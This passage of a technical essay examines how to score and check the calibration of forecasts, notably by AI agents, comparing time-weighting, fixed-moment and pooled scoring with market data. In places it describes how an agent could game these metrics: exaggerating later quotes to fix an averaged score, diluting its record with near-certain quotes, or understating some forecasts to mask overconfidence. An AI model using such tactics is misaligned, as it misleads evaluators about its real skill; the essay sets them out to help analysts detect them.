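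If the analyst gives every open day the same weight, the neglectful agent has a Brier score of 0.227, compared with 0.217 for an agent that moves to 25% on day 2. Miscalibration accounts for 0.004 of the 0.010 difference, because the neglectful agent forecasts 40% for events with a weighted frequency of 33%. The other 0.006 is lost discrimination, because giving the same forecast on both days doesn't separate likelier events from less likely ones.

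ACE's weights would hide the miscalibration. They give each question a total weight of one, and the event happens in 40 of the 100 questions, so the stale 40% quotes appear to come true exactly 40% of the time. The diligent agent still gets the better overall score, 0.231 against 0.240, but it wrongly looks worse calibrated because its day-1 quotes of 40% appear to come true 50% of the time. An analyst looking for stale quotes should therefore weight by scheduled length on questions that can end early.

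It also helps to sort the standing quotes by age. This is fair to an honest forecaster because the agent knows how old its quote is. In the example, the neglectful agent's new quotes come true 40% of the time and its day-old quotes 25%, which shows that the problem is failing to revise rather than poor first judgement.

Some AI agents fail to update their forecasts. In early runs of FutureSim, the DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts only on the first day and then kept advancing the calendar, so Goel and colleagues added prompts that encouraged them to update. GLM 5.1, which revised least of the models tested, rarely put high probabilities on wrong answers, but it still performed poorly.

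Prompts can also encourage agents to neglect their forecasts. Under one set of FutureSim instructions, agents should change a prediction only if they find specific new evidence, such as a news report. In the two-day example, the forecast should fall from 40% to 25% without any news, because a day on which the event doesn't happen is evidence too. The instruction matters less in FutureSim, where questions ask for short answers and have known resolution dates, than it would for questions about whether something will happen by a deadline.

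### Results from four ACE systems

Merkle and Hartman tested their split on four forecasting systems from ACE. Each system gave daily forecasts on the same 76 questions, for a total of 8,968 forecasts. The questions were open for 118 days on average. About 70% of them had two possible answers, and the others had three to five. The figures below use the scale from 0 to 2.

| | Overall score (lower is better) | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
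|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.353 | 0.198 | 0.607 |
| System 2 | 0.320 | 0.149 | 0.597 |
| System 3 | 0.333 | 0.138 | 0.573 |
| System 4 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.553 |

System 1 discriminated best but was the worst calibrated, and it finished last overall. System 2 discriminated almost as well and was much better calibrated, so it had the best overall score. Ranking the systems by calibration gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by discrimination. Someone who looked only at calibration would have picked System 4, which came third overall.

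A system can score well on discrimination even when its stated numbers are wrong, provided it separates likely from unlikely events, because the formula uses the observed frequency for each group of quotes instead of the quotes themselves. The covariance between quotes and outcomes depends on the stated numbers. On covariance, System 1 was the worst of the four and System 3 the best.

The small gaps in the table are uncertain. Merkle and Hartman's 90% interval for the difference in miscalibration between Systems 2 and 3 runs from −0.009 to 0.038, so it includes zero. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it reflects only the random relabelling of answers described below and leaves out the chance variation from having only 76 outcomes. The 8,968 daily forecasts do not add any outcomes. The scores also depend on how quotes are rounded. For System 2, rounding to the nearest 5% instead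 of the nearest 10% raised both miscalibration and discrimination by about 0.02, which is more than the 0.011 gap in miscalibration between Systems 2 and 3.

### What relabelling the answers does to calibration

The ACE questions covered elections, conflicts, financial markets and disease, and many had no natural "yes", so how often "answer A" was right would depend on the order in which someone had listed the answers. Merkle and Hartman therefore shuffled the answers to every question at random, split the score, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Questions with fewer than five answers got dummy answers with a probability of zero. Shuffling leaves the overall score unchanged but affects how much of it counts as miscalibration.

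It also changes the meaning of calibration, as Merkle and Hartman acknowledge. The score now measures how often an arbitrary answer proves right when the forecaster gives it 70%, rather than how often a particular kind of event happens when given that probability. If all the questions are yes/no, the base rate tends towards 50%, however rare the events are.

As a result, a consistent lean towards "yes" can vanish. Suppose an agent quotes 70% for some events that happen 60% of the time, and 30% for equally many events that happen 20% of the time. All its quotes are ten points too high. After shuffling, half of the questions enter the calculation as forecasts of "no". The 70% group now contains two kinds of forecast:

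- "yes" at 70%, which is right 60% of the time
- "no" at 70%, which is right 80% of the time

The agent's forecasts are right 70% of the time on average, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Hoga and Lehmann found this kind of bias on Metaculus, where forecasters gave too much probability to events that could happen early. To detect it in an AI agent, the analyst should keep the original labels for questions about whether something will happen. For questions with a clear status quo, Merkle and Hartman similarly suggest recording whether the status quo held, though they didn't do this in their example.

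Their method also requires every forecaster to answer the same questions on the same days. Carrying each forecast forward until the next revision fills most of the gaps in an AI agent's record, but not the days before its first forecast or the questions it skipped.

### Averaging the path before scoring it

The term "time-weighted" also describes a different calculation, which produces misleading calibration curves. The analyst averages each question's quotes over time into one probability, instead of weighting each quote separately, and then compares the averages with the outcomes.

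Averaging forecasts over time can make a calibrated forecaster look underconfident. For example, a forecaster gives a 50% chance of heads before a coin toss, then sees the result and revises the forecast to 100% or 0%. Both forecasts stand for the same length of time, and each is correct given what the forecaster knows when making it. The time-weighted average is 75% if the coin lands heads and 25% if it lands tails.

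| Method | Probability | Share of total weight | How often heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight each quote by time | 0% | ¼ | 0% |
| | 50% | ½ | 50% |
| | 100% | ¼ | 100% |
| Average each path first | 25% | ½ | 0% |
| | 75% | ½ | 100% |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of heads before a fair coin toss and 100% or 0% once the result is known, with each forecast standing for half the scoring period. Scoring each forecast separately, weighted by how long it stood, shows perfect calibration. Averaging the forecasts first makes the forecaster look badly underconfident, because the coin lands heads every time the average is 75%. But the forecaster never gave a forecast of 75%, and nobody could have known the average before the toss.

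The same problem arose with *Calibration City*, a website by the developer wasabipesto, which covered more than 130,000 markets from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. Users could group markets by their probability at a chosen point or by their time-weighted average probability. With the averages, markets appeared consistently underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50%. With the probability at each market's midpoint instead, Manifold looked almost perfectly calibrated and Kalshi, if anything, overconfident. Metaculus still looked underconfident. Averaging therefore seems to explain much of the pattern but not all of it. (The midpoint comparison has its own weakness if the midpoint depends on when a market actually ended.)

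The distortion affects every honest forecaster that revises, not just those that learn the outcome before the question closes. Suppose each question lasts n days, and let A be the average of the daily quotes p₁ to pₙ. Each day, an honest forecaster quotes the probability of the event given all the information it has received so far.

1. The outcome equals p_t on average, given what the forecaster knows on day t. The covariance between the outcome and p_t is therefore the variance of p_t across questions.
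2. Later quotes also equal p_t on average, so the covariance between p_t and any later quote is the variance of p_t too. This variance can only grow as the forecaster learns more.
3. The covariance between the outcome and A is the average of the n daily variances.
4. The variance of A is an average over all pairs of days, and each pair contributes the variance on the *earlier* of its two days. It is therefore never larger than the figure in step 3.

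The slope of a straight line fitted to the outcomes against A is the figure in step 3 divided by the figure in step 4. The slope is at least 1. If the forecaster ever revises, it is above 1, which makes the forecaster look underconfident. For the coin, the daily variances are 0 and 0.25, so the slope is 0.125/0.0625 = 2.

Averaging the forecasts before scoring them also makes the forecaster look more accurate. The coin forecaster's time-weighted Brier score is 0.125, since it scores 0.25 before the toss and 0 after it, but each of its averaged forecasts scores only 0.0625. Using the averaged score as a reward would also encourage dishonesty. An agent that quoted 40% for the first half of a question and now believes 60% would get the best expected score by quoting 80% for the second half, which brings its average to 60%.

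### Opening dates, quiet periods and late corrections

Even a correctly calculated time-weighted score depends on when the organisers open the question. The strike agent scores 0.35 on a question that opens on 1 June. If the question had opened on 1 May and the agent had quoted 50% throughout May, it would have scored 0.27. If the question had opened on 6 June and the agent had started at 30%, it would have scored 0.39. The agent's quotes from 6 June onwards are the same in all three cases. Scores from different question sets are therefore hard to compare.

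Long quiet periods can also hide differences between agents in a time-weighted score. Suppose two agents quote 50% for the first 170 days of a 180-day question about whether a merger will go through. A court then approves the merger, and one agent moves to 90% while the other stays at 50%. The merger goes through. Over the last ten days, the agents' Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, but their averages over the whole question are 0.237 and 0.250, because most of the score comes from months in which neither agent had much to learn.

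Late corrections improve the score only slightly for the same reason. The strike agent's move to 90% on the last day improves its average only from 0.39 to 0.35. If it had moved two days earlier, its average would have been 0.25. Time-weighting is reasonable if people relied on the forecast throughout, since most of them saw the worse number. It is less suitable if the forecast was used for a single decision on the last day. The method also tends to reward agents that revise often, since their forecasts have less time to become outdated.

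Schuler and colleagues propose giving later days more weight because they consider errors less excusable when more information is available. They use the name "time-weighted Brier score" only for this version. In its simplest form, day 1 has a weight of 1, day 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For the strike agent, this raises the last day's share of the weight from 10% to 18%, but the score only falls from 0.35 to 0.34 because the poor quote of 30% also came late.

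The change made little difference in their tournament data either. Scores with equal and rising weights had a correlation of 0.99 when both treated missing days as even odds. They still recommend rising weights, partly because the tournament's "superforecasters" (roughly its top 2%) stood out slightly more under them. In simulations, rising weights also measured forecasters' true skill more consistently than equal weights. But the simulations assumed that skill was correlated with habits such as starting early, and the advantage disappeared when Schuler and colleagues removed those correlations. The case for rising weights as a general default is therefore weak.

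When Metaculus adopted time-averaged scores in 2016, it acknowledged that a last-minute prediction would have very little effect on the score. It considered basing part of the score on the final prediction and the rest on the average.

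## Scoring the last quote or the quote at a chosen moment

An analyst can also score only one quote per question. This suits a forecast that is used only once, such as for a shipping firm's decision on 5 June about whether to reroute a vessel around the port strike. It also keeps any outcome from appearing twice on the calibration curve. Choosing the quote is hard, because several rules that sound alike select different quotes.

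### Which quote counts

Suppose again that the strike question is due to close on the evening of 10 June. The table shows which quote each rule selects if the strike ends that evening and if it ends on the evening of 5 June.

| Rule | Strike ends 5 June | Strike ends 10 June | Weight known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quote before resolution | 55% | 90% | No |
| Last quote before the scheduled close | none | 90% | Yes |
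| Quote standing at noon on 3 June | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| Quote standing three days before the scheduled close | none | 30% | Yes |
| Quote standing three days before resolution | 40% | 30% | No |

The rules that select a quote by when the event resolves use hindsight, which made an honest forecaster look miscalibrated in the two-day example. On 4 June, the agent can't tell whether its 55% will be its last quote or will be followed by two more. The rules tied to the calendar avoid this problem.

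Scoring fairly means losing some data. A score taken at the scheduled close leaves out every question that ended early. If the question is whether something will happen by a deadline, it ends early only when the thing happens. In the year-long example, only 314 of the 1,000 questions were still open at the start of December. An earlier scoring date keeps more questions.

An election or a basketball game resolves at about the same time whatever the outcome, so the rules mostly agree. They are more likely to disagree for wars, resignations and product launches, which can happen on any day.

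A moment defined as a fraction of a question's life has the same flaw if the analyst uses the question's actual lifespan. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) takes three snapshots of each of 120 prediction markets between the market's creation and its settlement. As expected, the last traded price became more informative from one snapshot to the next. However, traders could not have known at the time how far through its life the market was.

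"Resolution" can also refer to any of four times, which Gebele and Matthes (2026) separate in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*: when public information settles the outcome, when the market is scheduled to end, when the outcome becomes official, and when winners can collect. On the prediction market Polymarket, even an undisputed result becomes official only after a two-hour challenge period, and disputes take longer. A "last quote before resolution" may therefore come from someone who has already read the result. An AI agent with a search tool could do the same, so the cut-off should be set before the event rather than before the official result.

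The analyst must also choose the questions by their scheduled close. In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) analyzed 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 questions that had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of those questions were scheduled to resolve after that date, but including them raised the observed frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record.

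### What a late score rewards

The choice of moment can matter more than the choice of forecaster. The track-record page of Metaculus lets visitors pick the time at which to evaluate forecasts. For questions resolved by mid-March 2023, the community forecast, which combines the forecasts of the site's users, had a Brier score of 0.126 over all times. For roughly the same questions it scored about 0.092 at resolution, which was the page's default setting. The site also has a more elaborate method of combining forecasts, and that scored 0.120 over all times. Changing the moment thus improved the score by about 0.034, while changing the method improved it by 0.006. (It is unclear whether the all-times figure weighted forecasts strictly by how long they stood, so the comparison is approximate.)

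Most of that improvement comes from public news. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, followed prices on US professional basketball games on Kalshi. A contract on this exchange pays $1 if the event happens, so traders commonly read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. The Brier score improved from 0.204 a day before the game to 0.199 at the start. During play, the live price scored 0.164, while the pre-game price scored 0.211 over the same minutes, and anyone watching the scoreboard could have achieved most of that improvement.

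How much a late quote inflates a forecaster's score depends on when the news arrives. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected final prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts, plus prices at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. The average error fell steadily as the close approached, then dropped steeply on the last day. An agent scored on its last-day quote benefits from that drop even if it does nothing but read the news.

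Scoring only the last quote ignores earlier mistakes. Suppose two agents forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates at a meeting 15 days away. One quotes 70% for the first 14 days and the other quotes 20%. On the last day, a newspaper reports that the bank has decided to cut, both agents move to 97%, and the bank cuts. Both get a final-quote score of 0.0009, but the first agent's time-weighted score is 0.08 and the second's is 0.60.

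Late quotes also tend to be near 0% or 100%. In the data of Bürgi and colleagues, about two-thirds of prices were at or below 10 cents or at or above 90 cents. This leaves little evidence about whether events a forecaster puts at 40% or 60% happen that often. It also makes the average score depend on a few surprises. If an agent quotes 98% on 100 questions and 98 of the events happen, its Brier score is 0.0196, and the two misses account for 98% of it. A third miss would raise the score to 0.029. A perfectly calibrated agent answering 100 unrelated questions would have at least three misses about a third of the time, so two equally good agents can easily get quite different scores.

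Late scoring also affects incentives. When only the quote at the scheduled close counts, the score is strictly proper for that quote, so the agent does best by making it honest. Earlier quotes don't affect the score, so the agent has no incentive to make them useful to an organiser who wants forecasts before the close.

Late scores are still useful when the decision is made on the last day, and an agent that misses widely available news deserves a poor score. However, the final ranking may not hold for earlier dates. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, for instance, some language models beat the market at longer lead times but fell behind it near resolution.

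### Choosing the moment in advance

A fixed-date score can test forecasts before the news has made the outcome mostly clear. Metaculus normally takes its spot score when it reveals the community forecast. Many of its tournaments hide that forecast at first, because people could otherwise get decent scores by copying it. The spot score therefore uses the forecasts in place just before copying becomes possible. The same method suits an AI agent that can look up market prices, provided there is a period when no such prices exist.

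An agent that knows the scoring moment may do all its research just before it. An organiser can prevent this by drawing the moment at random between the opening and the scheduled close, and keeping it secret until the question is over. The expected score equals the time-weighted score, because every moment is equally likely to be drawn. (Draws that fall after an early resolution score zero, as under score truncation.) Scoring at one random moment is therefore a noisier version of time-weighting. It makes sense when collecting each quote is expensive, but an analyst who already has the full forecast history should average over it.

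An analyst must not choose the scoring date after seeing the results. The strike agent's Brier scores on different dates were 0.36, 0.20, 0.49 and 0.01, and an analyst could find a plausible-sounding reason to choose any of those dates. Publishing scores for several dates fixed beforehand avoids this problem and shows how the agent improves as it learns more.

The basketball data are a clean example because games have scheduled start times. Angelini and De Angelis compared prices a day ahead with prices at the start for 1,421 games. They fitted a straight line to the outcomes against the prices. A slope of 1 would mean that teams priced ten points higher win ten percentage points more often. The slope was 0.977 a day ahead and 0.985 at the start, each with a standard error of about 0.045. The market was well calibrated at both times and slightly more accurate at the start.

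### Calibration at different lead times

One might expect that result everywhere, because calibration can in principle be equally good at every lead time. A distant event is harder to forecast, but an honest forecaster can respond by staying closer to the base rate. Hoga and Lehmann assume that difficulty affects how precise forecasts are but not how well calibrated they are. They compare this to an archer who stands further back, whose arrows will scatter more widely but shouldn't all drift to one side.

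Prediction markets often don't behave that way. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 yes/no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. The main results come from Kalshi, whose contracts Le sorted into six topics, nine lead times and four trade sizes. For each combination, Le fitted the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price,

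where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The *calibration slope*, b, is 1 for a calibrated forecaster if a is zero. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. The constant a picks up a general lean towards "yes" or "no". With a at zero and a slope of 1.83, for example, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a real chance of about 83%.

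The average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before the close. Topics differed a good deal around that average:

| Topic | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
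| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too cautious at nearly every lead time. Sports prices were near calibrated within about a week of the market's close and much too cautious more than a month before it. Weather prices went from too cautious to too extreme as the day approached. Le suggests that traders overreact to weather forecasts, pushing the price too far when a storm is forecast.

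Part of this may come from comparing different contracts. A contract that opens on Monday and closes on Tuesday has no price a month before it closes, so only long-lived contracts appear at long lead times. To check, Le narrowed the data to 2,859 contracts that people had traded in each of four broader periods: under a day, a day to a week, a week to a month, and over a month. The political slopes were 1.34, 1.24, 1.34 and 1.63, so political prices were still too close to 50% in all four periods. The sports slope rose from 0.89 to 1.37. The weather and cryptocurrency slopes became erratic, which suggests that their pattern in the full data depends on which contracts exist at each lead time.

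The rise with lead time is also less clear on Polymarket. Political prices there were too cautious as well, with an average slope of 1.45, but beyond a month the slope was only 1.08. Le also measures lead time back from each contract's close, which uses hindsight if the event itself made the contract close early. Le estimates that about half of the variation among the slopes is noise. The finding about politics looks solid, but exactly how the slope rises from 0.99 to 1.32 deserves less trust.

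Bürgi and colleagues found almost no trend in calibration over a shorter period. They fitted a straight line to outcomes against prices, in plain probabilities, for the closing day and each of the ten days before it. The slope stayed between 1.02 and 1.04 while the average error fell a lot. Their method is less sensitive than Le's to distortions near 0% and 100%, where most of their prices lay. Still, their result suggests that forecasts can become much more accurate without becoming better calibrated.

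### Errors that cancel in a pooled curve

If calibration changes with lead time, a calibration curve that pools quotes from different lead times can look accurate even when the quotes at each lead time are miscalibrated. Suppose an agent quotes 70% on 100 different questions a month ahead, and 80 of those events happen. It also quotes 70% on another 100 questions a day ahead, and 60 of those events happen. Altogether, 140 of the 200 events happen, or 70%, so the expected calibration error for this group is zero. Yet the quotes were ten points too low a month ahead and ten points too high a day ahead.

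Weather contracts come close to this in practice. Their slope ranged from 0.69 in the last hour to 1.37 beyond a month. When Le pooled the lead times, the slope was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on trade size, and the expected calibration error was only 0.016. But by the slopes alone, a price of 80 cents meant about a 72% chance in the last hour and about an 87% chance beyond a month. Adjusting every price by the pooled slope would make the long-range prices slightly worse.

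Errors can also cancel between subjects. Political contracts appear nearly calibrated one to three hours before the close, with a slope of 0.93. Le found that this figure combined contracts on the Electoral College, with a slope of 1.81; a large group on the Trump administration, at 1.08; and a small group on the outgoing Biden administration, at −0.14. A negative slope means that events with higher prices happened less often. The Biden contracts made up only 3.6% of the trades in that period, but they helped pull the combined slope below 1.

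One remedy is to draw a separate calibration curve for each lead time. A few hundred questions leave little data for each curve, so they may support only two or three lead times. Using the same questions at each lead time helps separate changes in the forecaster from changes in the questions.

### The last ten minutes of a game

The largest change in calibration appears in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026), a study of 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games between March and May 2026. Moshrefi grouped the trades by the time left until the market closed at the end of the game. Prices were close to calibrated between four hours and half an hour before the end. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slope was 1.62 for basketball, 2.05 for baseball and 4.56 for hockey. Hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents in that period almost never won.

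Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions pay too much for insurance on the other side. Moshrefi also suggests that well-informed traders may leave, uninformed ones may arrive late, and traders may follow one another. Counting back from the end of the game could be a simpler explanation, which Moshrefi doesn't list. A late goal can send a game into overtime, so nobody knows during play exactly when it will end, and counting back from the end selects trades by what happened after them.

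An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. In each of 100 hockey games, a team trails by one goal with five minutes left:

- In 75 games, it loses without overtime.
- In 5 games, it scores twice and wins without overtime.
- In 20 games, it equalises, and then wins 10 of those games in overtime.

The trailing team wins 15 of the 100 games, so a well-calibrated market prices it at 15 cents. Suppose that overtime always puts the end of the game more than ten minutes away. Trades from the 20 overtime games then drop out of the "last ten minutes" group. In the remaining 80 games, the trailing team wins 5 times, or 6%, and the leading team, priced at 85 cents, wins 94% of the time. The calibration slope is ln(75/5) / ln(85/15) = 1.56, close to Moshrefi's figure for basketball, even though the market's prices were correct.

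The effect should be strongest in hockey, where goals are rare and a trailing team usually has to equalise before it can win, and this matches the order of the slopes. But selection may not explain everything. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier evidence of a real bias, a 2012 study by Lionel Page which found that prices for losing teams were too high in the last 15 minutes of sports events. Grouping trades by the game clock would help to separate the explanations, since traders can see the clock. This is feasible, because Angelini and De Angelis have already matched Kalshi prices to the clock for basketball. Until someone runs this test, the slopes for the last ten minutes are weak evidence about what traders believe.

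### What carries over to AI agents

Market prices have a reason to be cautious at long lead times that has nothing to do with belief, so AI agents may not be too cautious in the same way. A trader who buys a contract has to wait for the payout. In 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and "no" traded at around 96 cents for months. Read as a probability, that price implies a 4% chance that he would return. Gebele and Matthes point out that a buyer at 96 cents would earn about 4.2% for tying up money for most of a year, so the price is consistent with traders being nearly certain that he would not.

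They model a price as the probability times a discount for the wait. Yes and no prices add up to about a dollar, so when the discount makes the likely side cheaper, the unlikely side becomes more expensive and both move towards 50%. They estimated the discount from contracts that had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. Among prices of 90 cents or more, the gap between outcomes and prices widened by about 1.7 percentage points for every additional 100 days until settlement. Adjusting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of that trend, depending on how they estimated it.

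Those percentages are probably less reliable than they look. Gebele and Matthes left out markets in which a near-certain price later collapsed, so the weight given to a price depended on later events. This removes cases in which a high price was wrong, which makes the remaining high prices look too low. Prices of distant contracts have more time to collapse, so the filter could have created some of the trend attributed to the discount.

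The discount also can't account for most of what Le found. If traders want a 4% annual return, an event with a 90% chance should trade at about 86.5 cents a year ahead, which implies a slope of 1.18 at that price. A month ahead it should trade at 89.7 cents, which implies a slope of 1.01. Political contracts had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a week before the close, when the discount is negligible. Kalshi pays interest on the money traders tie up, and Gebele and Matthes found that its prices for near-certain outcomes stayed closer to a dollar than Polymarket's. If the discount were the main cause, Le's long-range slopes should be higher on Polymarket, but they are lower in all three topics that Le could compare.

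This discount doesn't apply to an agent that states a probability, because the agent has no money at stake. The agent could still pick it up by copying market prices or learning from them. Le also suggests that strong disagreement between traders keeps political prices near 50%, which would not affect an agent forecasting alone. Overreaction to fresh news, Le's explanation for the weather markets, seems more likely to affect an agent's forecasts, since a language model can also give too much weight to the latest article.

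The limited evidence on language models suggests that they are overconfident, whereas long-range markets are underconfident. *LEAP* (2026) compares a method that weighs pieces of evidence separately with a baseline in which a model produces the whole forecast at once. The baseline was sharply overconfident and put too much probability on the answer it rated most likely. On all four reported measures, the advantage of weighing evidence separately grew with the time between collecting the evidence and the resolution. Correcting a model like the baseline with Kalshi's long-range slopes would raise its 80% forecasts to 87% or more in most topics, making its overconfidence worse. An agent's slope has to be estimated from its own record, ideally from quotes at a few fixed lead times before the scheduled close.

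## Pooling every quote

All-quote pooling uses every quote an agent issues, whereas scoring one quote per question leaves out most of the quotes from an agent that revises often. The analyst puts all the quotes on all the questions into one list, weights them equally, and computes one calibration curve or one average score. The result describes a quote drawn at random from that list.

For the port strike, pooling gives a Brier score of 0.27, compared with 0.35 under time-weighting. Pooling counts each quote once, although the 30% quote stood for four days and the 90% quote for only one. This is reasonable if subscribers receive every new forecast and act on it straight away, but less so if people look up the forecast when they need it, because they are more likely to find a quote that stood for a long time. Pooling also can't be used to detect neglected forecasts, since a quote left standing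 for months counts no more than one replaced within the hour.

The two methods sometimes give similar results. In Metaculus data from March 2023, the community forecast on questions about AI had an average Brier score of 0.230 when sampled at evenly spaced times and 0.237 when every recorded prediction counted. Across all subjects the gap was much larger, 0.151 against 0.126, mostly because the second figure included groups of linked questions that the evenly spaced sample left out. The AI category had no such groups with yes/no answers, so its comparison is cleaner, although it covers only about 30 resolved questions.

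### Letting the agent choose when to quote

Under pooling, an agent decides how much each question counts, because it decides how often to update. If the agent is calibrated, the expected total of the gaps between outcomes and quotes is still zero. At any moment the weight is one if the agent issues a quote and zero if it doesn't. The agent knows this weight in advance, so the earlier derivation applies. The result holds even if the agent quotes only when it is confident, only after bad news, or fifty times on one question and once on another.

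In *The Blown Lead Paradox*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) use the same principle to test the live win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes. They looked at the first moment when a team's published chance of winning reached 95% with time left to play. The timing varies between games, but anyone watching the feed can identify the moment when it arrives, so selecting it doesn't make a calibrated feed look miscalibrated. If the feed is calibrated, these teams should go on to lose about as often as the published probabilities imply. In professional basketball, they lost more often.

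An analyst can spoil this property by deleting quotes that the agent sharply corrected within an hour. A sharp correction to a 90% quote is almost always downward, so the events behind the remaining 90% quotes will happen more than 90% of the time. Deleting a quote that merely repeats the previous one is harmless, because the agent knew at the time that it was repeating itself.

### Dilution

A miscalibrated agent's pooled error depends on how many quotes of each kind it issued. The mix doesn't matter for a calibrated agent, because every kind of quote has an expected gap of zero.

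Suppose an agent issues 100 quotes of 70%, and only half of the events happen. Its expected calibration error is 0.20. If it then adds 900 quotes of 99% on nearly settled questions, and 99% of those events happen, the pooled error falls to 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02.

| Added quotes of 99% | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
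| 9,900 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The agent is no better at uncertain questions than before. Quoting 99% nine times on each of 100 easy questions has the same effect as quoting it once on each of 900. An agent that automatically requotes every open question each hour could dilute its record this way without anyone intending it.

The Brier score does not reveal the problem. Pooling lowers it to 0.04, although the original forecasts scored 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The full calibration curve still shows the problem here, because events quoted at 70% happen only 50% of the time. But it would no longer do so if the agent also quoted 70% on 100 easier questions where 90% of the events happened.

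Pooling Kalshi prices across topics dilutes the political errors enough to hide how unreliable those prices were. Le found an expected calibration error of 0.117 for political contracts, an average gap of almost 12 percentage points, and no more than 0.022 for any of the other five topics. Politics made up about 13% of trading volume, while sports, with an error of 0.008, made up about 76%. Weighting each topic's error by its share of volume gives roughly 0.023. The error of a single pooled curve could be no higher, because combining topics can cancel errors but can't add to them.

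The mix of lead times has a similar effect. Gebele and Matthes scored daily prices from Polymarket markets in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. The Brier score was 0.032 for prices within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 for those more than 180 days away. Weighting their five lead-time groups by number of prices gives an average of 0.062, while weighting them equally gives 0.075. An agent that requotes mostly in the last month will therefore get a better pooled score than an equally able one that requotes mostly at the start.

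Separate curves for each stage avoid some of this. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) checked several forecasting methods at each point in a game. A simple model based on the score difference was poorly calibrated early on and improved towards the end, a change that a pooled curve would have obscured. ESPN's forecasts were generally well calibrated throughout, but they later did badly at the first crossing of 95%, which suggests that even separate curves can miss errors.

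A forecaster can also achieve calibration without any skill, as the rain example and Foster and Vohra's theorem showed. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the theorem's guarantee of long-run calibration holds for every bounded proper scoring rule, so measuring calibration with another such rule would not expose the lack of skill.

Pooling makes it easy for an agent to hide overconfident forecasts by deliberately understating others. Suppose an agent's 70% quotes have come true 50 times out of 100. If it then quotes 70% on 67 more events that are certain to happen, its 70% quotes will have come true 117 times out of 167, which is 70%, and the calibration error disappears. Its Brier score is worse than if it had quoted those 67 events honestly, because each understatement scores 0.09 instead of almost zero.

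### How many independent forecasts the record contains

Even without dilution, a pooled record contains far less information than its length suggests, because all the quotes on a path share one outcome. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information. Suppose a record has n quotes, with m on each question, and call the outcome minus the quote its error. If the errors of any two quotes on the same question have correlation r, then

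effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

The denominator is called the *design effect*. Every quote counts in full if r is 0, while at r = 1 each question counts as one forecast, no matter how many quotes it has.

The four ACE systems that Merkle and Hartman compared each issued 8,968 daily forecasts on 76 questions, an average of 118 per question. If every question had exactly 118 forecasts and r were 0.9, the effective sample size would be

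8,968 / (1 + 117 × 0.9) = 8,968 / 106.3 ≈ 84.

The table shows how the answer varies with r. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for an observed frequency near 50%.

| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,968 | ±1 point |
| 0.1 | 706 | ±4 points |
| 0.5 | 151 | ±8 points |
| 0.9 | 84 | ±11 points |
| 1 | 76 | ±11 points |

A correlation of 0.9 between the errors of two quotes is plausible when little is changing. For a calibrated agent, the correlation between an earlier error and a later one can be derived in three steps.

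1. The earlier error equals the later error plus the revision between the two quotes.
2. The agent already knows the revision when it makes the later quote, and given what it knows then, the later error averages zero. The revision and the later error are therefore uncorrelated, and the covariance of the two errors is the variance of the later one.
3. For a calibrated agent, the variance of an error is the expected Brier score at that time. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives r = √(later Brier score / earlier Brier score).

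If the expected Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.16 between two dates, the correlation r is √0.8, or about 0.89. It becomes small only when the outcome is almost clear by the time of the later quote.

Real questions stay open for different lengths of time, which usually reduces the effective sample size further. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives the standard correction, which replaces m with the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Suppose 38 of the 76 questions have 20 quotes each and the other 38 have 216. The total is still 8,968, but m is now about 199 and the effective sample size drops to 50. That is fewer than the number of questions, because the long ones supply over 90% of the quotes. Noonan warns that the correction assumes the group sizes are unrelated to what is being measured. Questions that close when the event happens violate this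 assumption, because their short paths all end in "yes".

A dataset's effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. In one of Noonan's examples, the same 1,000 rows from a collection of documents were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. Each point on a calibration curve likewise has its own effective sample size. If 500 quotes near 70% come from 12 questions, the effective sample size at that point is little more than 12.

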